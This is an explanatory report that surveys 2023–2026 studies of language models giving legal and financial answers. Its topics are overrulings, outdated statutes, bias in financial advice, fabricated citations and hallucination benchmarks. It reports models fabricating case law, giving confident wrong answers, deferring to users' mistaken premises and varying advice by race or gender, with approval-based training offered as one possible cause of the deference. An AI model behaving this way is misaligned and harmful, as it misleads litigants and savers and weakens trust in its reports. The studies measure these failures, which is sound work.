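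Lawyers check whether a precedent still stands with a citator, a database that lists the later decisions citing a case and marks those that criticise, limit or overrule it. The best known are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. A lawyer who looks up *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in either sees a warning and a link to *Dobbs*. The lawyer still has to read the later opinion, since a court can overrule a case on one point and leave the rest in force.

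Dahl and colleagues had tested models' memory of overrulings. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested whether models could recognise an overruling when given the text. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court decisions, each matching an overruling decision with the case or cases it overruled. Five models received the full overruling opinion, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and were asked which case it overruled, whether it overruled a particular earlier case, and whether that earlier case overruled the later one.

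| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

*Correct answers, from Zhang and colleagues.*

On the second question, GPT-5 denied 55 of the 236 overrulings, so a lawyer who pasted in the opinion and asked about the older case would have been told almost a quarter of the time that it still stood. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, which is safer but not very useful when the opinion contains the answer.

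The third question was meant to test whether models understand the order of events, but the right answer was always no, so a model that never confirms anything would score 100%. Qwen3's 97% is therefore weak evidence of that understanding. GPT-5's result is more convincing because the model also confirmed most of the real overrulings. Some open answers got the order of events wrong. For example, when asked what a 1914 decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925.

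The first question was hard partly because the marking was strict. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, and a model that named only one got no credit.

GPT-5 identified 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of the earlier ones, though that last group has only 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues think old legal language is harder for models trained mostly on modern text. The famous modern overrulings may also have been in GPT-5's training data, and the test can't distinguish recalling an overruling from identifying it in the text. The tested models are from 2025, and later models may score differently.

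### Which version of a statute applies

When a legislature amends a statute, it usually changes a section's words but keeps its number. A model can therefore cite the correct section but state an outdated rule. Most legal benchmarks would miss this error because they assume that the governing rule is fixed, as *CALRK-Bench* (2026) points out.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) builds a test around such changes in German law. In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to a landlord's notice to leave, and the landlord rejects the objection because it lacks a handwritten signature. The landlord would have been right before January 1, 2025, but an email has been enough since then.

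Other questions must be answered under the law in force when the events happened. For example, if a police officer ordered a blood sample in March 2017 from a driver who seemed drunk, without asking the judge on duty, the order was unlawful, because the police gained the power to do this in traffic cases only in August 2017. A model that applies today's version of the law will get this wrong.

A language model wrote the questions and answers. Two senior law students and a lawyer checked them and kept 312 of 697. The test compares how models perform when they answer from memory, with ordinary web search, and with date-filtered search. The date-filtered search extracts the date from the question and covers only the versions of the law in force on that day. Another model graded the responses, and its marks agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample.

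| Model and type of question | From memory | With web search | With date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law changed after the cutoff | 14% | 17% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after the cutoff | 5% | 56% | 70% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law applies | 35% | 45% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law applies | 15% | 63% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law applies | 12% | 15% | 48% |

*Answers with full marks for applying the right version of the law, from Prior and colleagues. The last three rows cover questions about a single provision, and the last column shows one of two similar filtered systems.*

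Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions about recent changes, but none of its answers earned full marks for reasoning. Conclusions alone can overstate a model's knowledge, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer that it can get right by chance. The scores from memory may also be slightly too low, because the prompt included instructions to rely only on the legal texts provided, though none were, and to decline if information was lacking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions.

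Web search scored 20 to 24 points out of 100 lower on questions set before late October 2014 than on later ones. Search engines may favour recent pages, which is usually what people want but is unhelpful when the old law applies. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment that found a similar preference in language models. Researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing the wording, and a model used to rank the passages moved the newer-looking ones up.

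Models can miss changes made after training, and they can also apply current law to old events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), which draws its cases from court judgments, models scored over 70% when the newer law governed and below 25% when the older one did. The evidence that models have a built-in preference for new law is mixed, since Prior and colleagues found a significant gap between older and newer questions only with web search. A simpler explanation is that models tend to apply whichever version of the law is most prominent in their training text or search results.

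### What the remedies leave unsolved

The easiest remedy is to put the date and place in the question. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* found that simple hints about which period's law applies improved results substantially. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who followed that answer could leave out a condition and have a claim refused.

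But including a date in the question cannot give the model a rule it never learned. The German questions about recent amendments all included a date, and models without documents still mostly applied the wrong version of the law. Users also have to know which date matters. Someone filling in a tax return in January may give the current date when the tax depends on the day they sold the shares.

Making the model search, which OpenAI also recommended to Jenkin, ensures that it looks something up, but not that it finds or uses the right version. In the German test, search was optional for ChatGPT and Claude, but DeepSeek V3.2 received web results for every question. With them, its share of answers applying the right version rose only from 12% to 15%. DeepSeek saw short extracts rather than whole pages, so a better search might have helped more.

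The date filter worked best, and accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed it from the same system and tested some of the questions. The filter needs a collection of laws that records when each version was in force. Germany has no official, public, machine-readable database of this kind, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) takes a related approach for China. Law students labelled provisions from 13 versions of three statutes with the dates each was valid, to help train search agents to keep to the right period.

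A filter also depends on finding the right date in the question, and a dispute may involve several dates, such as when the parties signed a contract, when one broke it and when the other sued. Even with the right provisions, the models earned full marks for reasoning on only about half the questions about recent changes.

A date on a page also doesn't show that the page is still right. The ISA factsheet is official, recent and clear about when its rule begins. A system that filtered by start date would select it for a question about May 2027 and answer £12,000, unless someone had recorded that the government withdrew the plan. Citators keep such records for court decisions, using people and software to track how later courts have treated each case. A chatbot answering a saver's question about next year's allowance usually has no comparable record to draw on.

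## Advice that changes with who asks and how, 2024–2026

A chatbot can apply the right country's current rules and still give two people different advice for no good reason. Researchers test for this with audits, which compare the answers to questions that differ in one detail, such as the asker's name.

### Changing one detail at a time

An audit also has to repeat the unchanged question, because a chatbot's figures can vary from one attempt to the next.

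Suppose a tester asks a model how much of $100,000 to put in stocks, 100 times as David and 100 times as Susan. The answers average 62% for David and 58% for Susan, but individual answers typically differ from those averages by about 10 points. A single answer to David could easily differ from a single answer to Susan by 4 points by chance. Averages of 100 answers vary much less, and the gap between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a 4-point gap is probably real.

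In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer for a car. Names common among Black women led to the least favourable results, but including a relevant number in the prompt counteracted the bias. Those models are now old, and later audits have applied the method to saving and investing.

### Seven chatbots and three households

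In June 2026 the *Journal of Financial Planning* published an audit of seven chatbots by Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini. Peat (2026) describes it in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, written for the University of Georgia, where Chatterjee teaches. The researchers asked the chatbots about a family's emergency fund, a retired couple's yearly withdrawals and a cautious 30-year-old's investments, changing only the race and gender of the head of the household. They used free versions during one week in August 2025 and compared a White man, a White woman and an African American man (Quartz, 2026). White's *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think* gives the ranges.

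| Question | Range across chatbots | Effect of race and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency fund for a family of four earning $100,000 | $19,500 to $37,500 | ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek suggested more for women and African Americans; Claude suggested $37,500 for everyone |
| Yearly withdrawal for a retired couple | 4% or 5% | Accounts disagree |
| $300,000 for a cautious 30-year-old | 15% to 40% in stocks; Gemini declined to answer | DeepSeek put 75% in bonds for the African American man's household and 30% for the other two |

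*From Peat, Quartz and White.*

Much of the range in emergency funds may come from the rule of thumb, often recommended by advisers, of saving three to six months of spending. Three months at $6,500 is $19,500, and six months at $6,250 is $37,500. A chatbot that used three months on one run and six on the next would roughly double its figure, regardless of who asked.

The number of runs therefore matters, but Peat, Quartz and White do not report it. Quartz does report statistically significant differences between chatbots in the emergency funds they recommended, so the researchers presumably had several answers from each chatbot, though these could be the answers for the different households. If each chatbot answered each version once, the audit cannot separate the effect of race or gender from chance.

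Peat reports that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% a year for every household. White reports that two of them said 5%, and Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some households and 4% for others. By the last two accounts, the advice was not uniform even on this question, and the difference is $5,000 a year on savings of $500,000.

DeepSeek's bond figures are harder to attribute to chance. Its advice would put $225,000 of the $300,000 into bonds for the African American household and $90,000 for the others. But Meta AI gave the same household its highest share of stocks, so the chatbots did not consistently steer Black investors towards safer investments.

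### Audits with many more answers

In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), researchers at Bond University in Australia described each of 1,000 invented investors to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per model. The models chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks. Depending on the model, 83% to 92% of investors were given the same portfolio all five times.

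Gender and ethnicity had small effects in some models. Claude chose slightly riskier portfolios for women than for men, and Gemini chose slightly safer ones for investors who were not White. The researchers gave the example of a borderline investor, because effects are largest in such cases. Gemini's estimated chance of choosing the riskiest portfolio for him was 37% if he was White and 27% to 29% if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian. They detected neither a gender nor an ethnicity effect in ChatGPT, though their test could have missed a small one.

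The choice of chatbot mattered more. For the same White investor, the estimated chance of the riskiest portfolio was 4% with ChatGPT, 17% with Claude and 37% with Gemini.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 Americans write their own prompts rather than using invented profiles, which list every fact neatly in a way real users rarely do. They took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender, added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, and sent them to GPT-5.2. This separates the label's effect on the advice from differences in what men and women write.

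Labeling a prompt as coming from a woman lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points, or $540 on a $100,000 portfolio. Prompts that women actually wrote lowered it by another 0.96 points, regardless of the label. Women wrote more about debt and safe deposits, and men wrote more about stocks. Race labels had no detectable effect.

The label's effect, a gap of 0.54 percentage points, is too small for a single user to notice. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same prompt five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by about 6.5 points. A tester using one prompt would therefore need nearly 1,200 answers with each label before the gap reached twice its standard error. The effect still matters because it shifts advice to millions of women in the same direction. In simulations of people who followed the advice every year, those using women's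 prompts had $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60, mostly from holding less in stocks.

The gaps can be much larger when the model has to estimate a person's finances. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, asked GPT-4o to advise invented Indians whose income and assets were not given, and to estimate their finances before and after the advice. Across 1,404 profiles that did not mention caste or district, the starting estimates were on average 60% higher for men than for women. A few very large estimates, mostly for older people, inflated that figure, and the median gap was only 8%.

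Mahajan ran each profile only once, but having thousands of profiles partly makes up for that when estimating averages. Naming the person's district seemed to shrink the starting gap to 2.5%. However, the people in those profiles were all the same age, while those in the others ranged from 18 to 70, so the district may not be the reason.

Caste also changed the estimates. After the advice, the model put people from the Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded group, about 114,000 rupees behind those in the General category. When Mahajan left caste out, the estimates were close to those for the General category, so the model's default matched a relatively privileged group.

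### Reasonable adjustment or unfair treatment

Some differences in advice are fair. Chatterjee suggested to Peat that a model might recommend a larger emergency fund to a Black man because he could take longer to find a new job. If discrimination lengthens his search, an adviser who ignored it would leave him with too small a fund. He may also have less saved already. The Economic Policy Institute reports that 41.4% of Black adults in the United States had three months' expenses saved in 2024, compared with 60.3% of White adults.

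Those figures describe the savings of groups, though, not the risk of losing a job, and the man in the Georgia audit had already stated his own job, income, family and housing. Bond's researchers argue that once an adviser knows a client's finances, gender and ethnicity should not affect the portfolio.

If cash earns 2% a year and stocks earn 6%, a larger fund with an extra $10,000 in cash also costs about $5,700 in lost returns over ten years. But a family that runs out of cash and borrows $10,000 on credit cards at 20% would pay $2,000 in interest in one year. Which mistake is worse depends on how secure the job is, and the user has better information about that than the model.

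According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research by Choukhmane and colleagues, gender differences could be reasonable guesses or biased patterns from training data. If they are guesses, the model could state them so that users could reject them. It could also ask how long the user's last job search took, so that it would not need to use race as a clue.

The results so far do not fit the idea that models are adjusting for real differences in risk, because those differences would not reverse from one model to another. DeepSeek and Meta AI moved the same Black household's investments in opposite directions. Claude gave women slightly riskier portfolios, and GPT-5.2 gave them slightly safer ones.

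### How much depends on one answer

The user's stated attitude to risk affects investment advice far more than race or gender does. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four GPT models 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 investments. They fitted a simpler statistical model to predict each portfolio from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the prediction.

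In most of the models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight. Age and the number of years until the client needed the money counted for much less, and income for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. Requiring a web search made GPT-4o consider more details when choosing how much cash to hold, but made its choice of stocks depend even more on a few. It also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios for different clients more alike.

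Nobody knows how much weight risk tolerance should get, so a heavy weight is not necessarily wrong. Ross and Lo argue only that no single detail should determine the advice. For example, a client who enjoys risk but needs the money for a house next year should not hold mostly stocks. Newer models may handle such cases better, since Bond's researchers found that the time horizon strongly influenced all three models they tested.

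Relying on one answer is riskier if people answer inconsistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey in which the same people answered the same question in 2007 and 2009. They chose one of four statements, ranging from taking substantial financial risks to taking none. Of 3,712 people, 41% chose a different statement the second time.

The researchers built profiles of 800 of these households and made two otherwise identical versions of each, one with the person's 2007 answer and one with the 2009 answer. They asked seven models what percentage of the household's savings should be in stocks. For 200 of the households, they also sent each prompt twice, unchanged.

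| Model | Shift when the answer changed | Shift when nothing changed | Money moved on $100,000 when the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 points | 1.0 | $24,100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 points | 2.8 | $27,400 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 points | 1.0 | $32,200 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 points | 4.2 | $34,300 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 points | 1.5 | $34,700 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 points | 1.7 | $34,900 |
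| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 points | 0.6 | $35,100 |

*Average shifts in the recommended percentage in stocks, from Bakshi and colleagues. The last column is calculated.*

If the stock market then fell by 30%, the version of the client with more in stocks would lose about $7,200 to $10,500 more than the other version. The swing was largest for people under 40. They changed their answers more often, and the models also reacted more strongly to each change.

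Some people in the American survey had good reasons to change their answer, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 171 people in Germany and Switzerland who had rated their attitude to risk twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. Changing only the rating moved the advice by 11 to 18 points on average, about as much as the 10 to 16 points in the American survey when people who had not changed their answer were included.

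### How far advice should follow a changed answer

Advice should respond to a changed answer, but perhaps not fully. Bakshi and colleagues estimate the right proportion with a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ, the correlation between people's two answers, was 0.47, and R², the share of the variation in answers predicted by age, wealth and the other profile facts, was 0.21. This gives λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If a client's circumstances suggest level 2 on the four-level scale and the client picks level 3, the best estimate of their real attitude is about 2.33.

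By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times as strongly as they should have. The estimate treats every changed answer as noise. It also assumes that a model told "this answer is very reliable" reacts as it would to a client's true attitude. If the answers' reliability is above 0.47, the excess is smaller. At 0.8, higher than any single question of this kind is known to reach, Claude Sonnet 5.5's reaction would be about right, and the other six models would still overreact by 30% to 50%.

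The researchers do not claim that models are worse than human advisers. They cite Rumpf and colleagues, who found that one model's advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' did. But human advisers often give similar portfolios to quite different clients, so their advice is consistent but not well suited to each client.

Warning the models that the answer was unreliable reduced the swings, but it also raised the share of stocks they recommended to clients who had refused all financial risk. That share rose from 4% to 22%, an extra $18,000 in stocks for every $100,000 invested.

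Asking the client worked much better. The researchers showed the models a previous answer and a new one that was one level away, and had the adviser ask about the change. When the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed the change, the advice still followed it. The replies were scripted and unambiguous, and the models did not have to come up with the question, so this would probably work less well in real conversations.

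### American rules when nobody names a country

Leaving the country out of a question can matter as much as leaving out a financial fact. In the 2026 Which? test, some chatbots answered British questions with American rules, such as the 60 to 180 days for travel insurance.

These individual answers do not show how often the leaning occurs. An audit could measure it by sending each question in three versions, naming the UK, the United States or neither. If the answers to the version that names neither country usually match the American ones, the model defaults to American advice. Mahajan used the same approach with caste. The tests would have to cover chatbot apps as well as the models behind them, because an app may also use the person's location or earlier conversations.

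Most of the financial audits above could not have detected this leaning because their clients were American. The default is usually right for American users, which may be why it attracts little attention in the United States. A British user will notice the mistake if the answer is in dollars, but may not if it is a number of days.

### When the user's assumption is wrong

People also include mistaken beliefs in their questions. A model may answer as if these beliefs were true, as ChatGPT and Copilot did with the £25,000 ISA allowance and GPT-4 did with the imaginary dissents. It may also correct them, as the legal research tools often did in the 2024 test.

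The financial evidence is mixed as well. In the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, most people would have had to change their habits to follow GPT-5.2's advice. But the advice also depended on how people framed their questions. Prompts from people who had missed at least one of five questions about basic finance led to advice to hold fewer stocks and, in the simulations, to $46,000 less at age 60.

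Lou and Shin expect models to build on the mistaken legal premises of people without a lawyer, but they base this on other research and did not test it. In a small experiment, they added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. But the models are old, the typing errors came as often as every second word, and an exam question with typos still contains all the legally relevant facts.

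A direct test would be simple. In a state where landlords have thirty days to return a deposit, a tester could ask:

- "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?"
- "My landlord has thirty days to return my deposit, right?"
- "My landlord has sixty days to return my deposit, right?"

If a model answers the open question correctly but agrees when the user suggests "sixty days", it can produce the correct rule but has deferred to the user. A model that answers sixty days both times has probably learned an outdated or foreign rule. Repeating each version of the question would show how often the wording changes the answer.

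None of the audits above covers legal advice, so they cannot show whether a tenant's name, dialect or first language affects what a chatbot tells them about an eviction. The financial results do not settle this, because a recommended percentage in stocks can shift slightly, while a filing deadline is either right or wrong. Bias in legal advice might instead appear in whether the model encourages someone to sue, how much it suggests they settle for, or whether it sends them to a lawyer.

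### Likely causes

Training text is the most obvious possible cause. A model trained on many descriptions of women as cautious savers is likely to give cautious advice when the user is a woman. Mahajan's results fit this explanation, because GPT-4o's guesses about people's finances closely followed the relative wealth of India's states, which it could only have learned from text. A similar process could produce an American default, if American pages make up much of the English text about tax and insurance. But none of these researchers changed a model's training text to see whether the advice changed, so the evidence is indirect.

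Training on human approval could add to the problem. After pretraining, developers ask people to rate or compare answers, then train the model to write more like the preferred ones. If raters like being agreed with, the model learns to agree, and it can also learn any stereotype they share about who should take risks. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* names this training as one of two main sources of bias, but the audit tested only finished models. Showing the effect would require comparing the same model's answers before and after this stage.

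Missing facts about the user are the cause of varying advice with the best experimental support. One clarifying question removed nearly all of the change in advice caused by a mistaken answer about risk. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced people's own prompts with a structured one that set out their finances, GPT-5.2's advice about spending after a job loss improved. Differences in the advice given to men and women were also small in Bond's audit, which used complete profiles, and large in Mahajan's, where the model had to fill in missing facts. That comparison is only suggestive, because the models, countries and measures all differed.

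Users may not know which facts matter, so they cannot be expected to supply them all. Lou and Shin cite Yang and colleagues, who found that models given incomplete requests answered anyway 41.1% of the time, filling the gaps with their own assumptions. In the Which? test, every chatbot asked for a salary before estimating a mortgage, which obviously requires one. The right size for an emergency fund depends just as much on how quickly the user could find another job, but a chatbot can produce a plausible figure without asking.

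## Whether newer models make fewer of these errors, 2023–2026

Most tests of legal and financial answers compare models from a single year. Few have measured a trend by giving older and newer models the same task under the same conditions. The best models now answer far more hard questions correctly than the best models of 2025, and some rarely misreport a document they are given. But when researchers asked ChatGPT's free models to draft court documents, the model from late 2025 fabricated more citations than the one from mid-2024.

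### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested eight models released between late 2023 and late 2025. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so these are the models a self-represented litigant would most likely have used. They collected court filings that contained AI hallucinations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. In one prompt, a magistrate judge wanted to refuse a woman a waiver of court fees. The prompt listed her income, debts and bank balance, and told the model to write her objection and cite relevant cases.

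The models wrote more than 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document. The researchers checked them in CourtListener and Westlaw and counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names as fabricated.

| Model | Released | Fabricated, as a share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2023 and early 2024 | about 25% |
| GPT-4o, early versions | Mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 6.57% |

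The fabrication rate fell by about 95% and then rose fivefold, though GPT-5.1 still fabricated far less than GPT-3.5. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because a gap this large would appear only about once in a thousand experiments if GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were equally reliable.

The eight models probably answered without searching the web. Liu and colleagues' description of the experiment does not mention web search, and they identify the models by dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI uses for developer access. Models used that way search only if the developer adds a search tool. Someone using the free version of ChatGPT might have received fewer fabrications if it looked up cases.

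The test also stops at November 2025. OpenAI has since released several models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these results don't show whether the rate kept rising or fell again.

The experiment does not explain the rise either. One possible reason is that newer models cite more cases per document, so they may run out of well-known ones. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, and the cases it cited had a median of over 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had the lowest fabrication rate, so citing less famous cases does not by itself lead to more fabrication.

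Models do much worse when they have to supply a particular case than when they draft freely and can choose cases they can recall. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) used 1,000 American court opinions to test whether 20 models could retrieve or complete specific citations from memory. Even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100, and over 94% of the models often gave misleading answers instead of declining. Larger models and models with extra legal training did little better. Telling the models that they could express uncertainty reduced confident fabrications but did not stop them. A model that fabricates only 1% of the citations in a freely drafted brief may therefore still fail to find the precedent a lawyer needs.

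### From one citation to a whole brief

A lawyer can be sanctioned for a single invented case, so the rate per document matters more to users than the rate per citation. If a model fabricates each citation with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a document with 20 citations contains at least one fabrication is

1 − (1 − r)²⁰

| Fabrication rate per citation | Average number in 20 citations | Chance of at least one |
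|---|---|---|
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 5 | over 99% |
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 0.2 | 22% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 1.3 | 74% |

Even the best of the eight models would put an invented case in more than one in five briefs. The risk rises with the number of citations. If 1.23% of citations are invented, a brief with 5 citations has a 6% chance of containing at least one, and a brief with 40 has a 39% chance.

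Fabrications are probably not independent in practice. A model may fabricate several cases in a brief on an area of law its training covered poorly, and none in the next. This clustering would leave more briefs without fabrications, so 74% is probably too high for GPT-5.1. In the extreme case, where every document with a fabrication consisted entirely of fabrications, only 6.57% of documents would be affected.

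### Hard questions answered from memory

A second series of results shows steady improvement. AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers 42 topics in six fields, including law and business. One legal question is which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas decision. The answer is Faulkner County, and a model that answers Polk County loses a point.

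The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Declined questions and partly correct answers count as zero. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of 36 models, at 4.8. Only two others scored higher than the zero a model would get by declining every question.

By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best net score on that version of the test, 44, according to Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard. Artificial Analysis then replaced the questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new set has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and excludes those that had become too easy or that the company had published. Most models score lower on the new set, but Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, with 79% of answers correct, in Artificial Analysis' December 2026 leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

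The model answered 79% of questions correctly, and subtracting the share it got wrong leaves 67%, so it was wrong on about 12%. On the remaining 9%, it gave a partly correct answer or declined to answer. The same subtraction gives the error rates of earlier models.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Wrong, of those not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
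| GPT-5, November 2025 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | Revised | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

*Partly calculated from rounded scores published by Artificial Analysis. The models ran at high reasoning settings where these were available.*

When Claude 4.1 Opus gave a definite answer, it was wrong 46% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 is wrong about 13% of the time, on questions that are harder for most models. Newer training data explains little of this improvement, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025. The original questions were filtered for ones that were hard for the leading models of 2025, which lowered those models' scores in particular and may slightly exaggerate the gain. But this is unlikely to account for the rise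 in the best accuracy from 39% to 67%.

The last column is the test's hallucination rate, which rose for Claude. Of the original questions that each model did not get right, Claude 4.1 Opus gave a wrong answer to 48% and Claude Fable 5.1 to about 73%. The newer model can answer many more questions correctly, but when it can't, it more often gives a false answer. Part of the increase may be because the questions that a strong model still misses could be unusually misleading. Either way, Claude Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors than its predecessors mainly because it can answer more questions correctly, and it still gives wrong answers to more than half of the rest.

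Google's models have changed in the opposite direction. Jackson and colleagues reported that in November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate at 26%. In December 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was about 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. But its net score was no higher than the third-best result, 64, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. A tenant who will act on the answer without checking it might be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon, while a lawyer who checks everything might be better off with Claude Fable 5.2.

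A low hallucination rate alone does not show that a model is useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, but it presumably declined to answer almost every question.

Artificial Analysis now bases 5% of its overall ranking of models on the hallucination rate and 10% on accuracy on the same questions. This gives developers who want a high rank some reason to teach their models to decline to answer rather than guess, but they have a much stronger reason to improve coding, which counts for 25%.

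The gains are averages over fields as different as health and software, so progress in law or business could have been faster or slower. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and GPT-5.1 had the best in business. GPT-5.1 also came second overall, in the same month that its free default version fabricated 6.57% of its citations in the Princeton test. The two tests may have used different settings, and their instructions also differed. The AA-Omniscience prompt instructed the model to say when it did not know the answer, while the Princeton drafting prompts instructed it to cite cases and gave it no natural place to say that it had none.

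### Legal work with the documents supplied

Lawyers often need a model to read contracts or evidence rather than recall law. Artificial Analysis tests this with 120 private tasks written by Harvey, five for each of 24 practice areas. In a similar public task, an agent reads the contracts of a company for sale, looks for clauses that a change of owner would trigger, and writes a report for the buyer's team.

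When Artificial Analysis launched Harvey LAB-AA in July 2026, it graded only whether the work met every item on Harvey's list. Claude Fable 5 met every item on 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 of the 28 models did so on none (Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026)). Harvey then found that hallucinations strongly influenced which work lawyers preferred. The current version of the test therefore also compares each piece of work with the documents the agent received (Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*). A single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for that task to zero.

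| Model (setting) | Items met | Tasks passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (High) | 92.5% | 13.3% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 90.6% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |

*From Artificial Analysis. "Tasks passed" averages the verdicts of three models that act as judges.*

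At most settings, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about four across the 120 tasks. This result is the strongest evidence that a current model can handle legal documents with very few serious false statements. Claude Fable 5.2 had about 90 material hallucinations and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 about 200. The ranking differs from the one for answers from memory, where Claude Fable 5.2 came first. A law firm that chose a model by its general knowledge could therefore get one that misreports contracts more than ten times as often as the best alternative.

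Even the most faithful models passed few tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the items at its highest setting but passed only 15% of the tasks, because it still left things out. Muse Spark 1.3 met more items than any other model in the table, but it probably failed many tasks it would otherwise have passed because it invented statements.

Between September and November 2026, the share of tasks passed by OpenAI's top model rose from 8.6% to 15.0%. Its rate of material hallucinations did not improve, but it was already so low that the difference between 0.03 and 0.06 is only three or four errors. These scores cannot be compared with those from July, because Harvey revised the tasks and Artificial Analysis changed the grading.

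The judges are three language models, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis found that they hardly favoured their own work, but they could all miss the same errors. The check also compares the work with the supplied documents, so it mainly tests accurate reading. An agent that scores well could still invent a precedent when a court deadline is near and it hasn't been given any case law.

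### More authorities and more errors in Japanese exam answers

A model can write better legal analysis than an earlier one and still cite more false authorities. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* tested Claude 3 Opus from February 2024, GPT-4o from November 2024 and o3 from April 2025. All three are now old, so the results are weak evidence of current models' error rates, but they allow a comparison between generations.

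Each model answered 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams in three ways: with no help, with sample answers, and with sample answers plus the text of relevant statutes. Law professors graded the 189 essays. A law graduate then marked each mention of a statute or precedent as false if it did not match a real one or misquoted the content. In the pooled results, 66.9% of precedent mentions and 14.8% of statute mentions were false.

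| Model | Average grade, no help | Authorities mentioned per essay, no help | False, no help | False, with statutes supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
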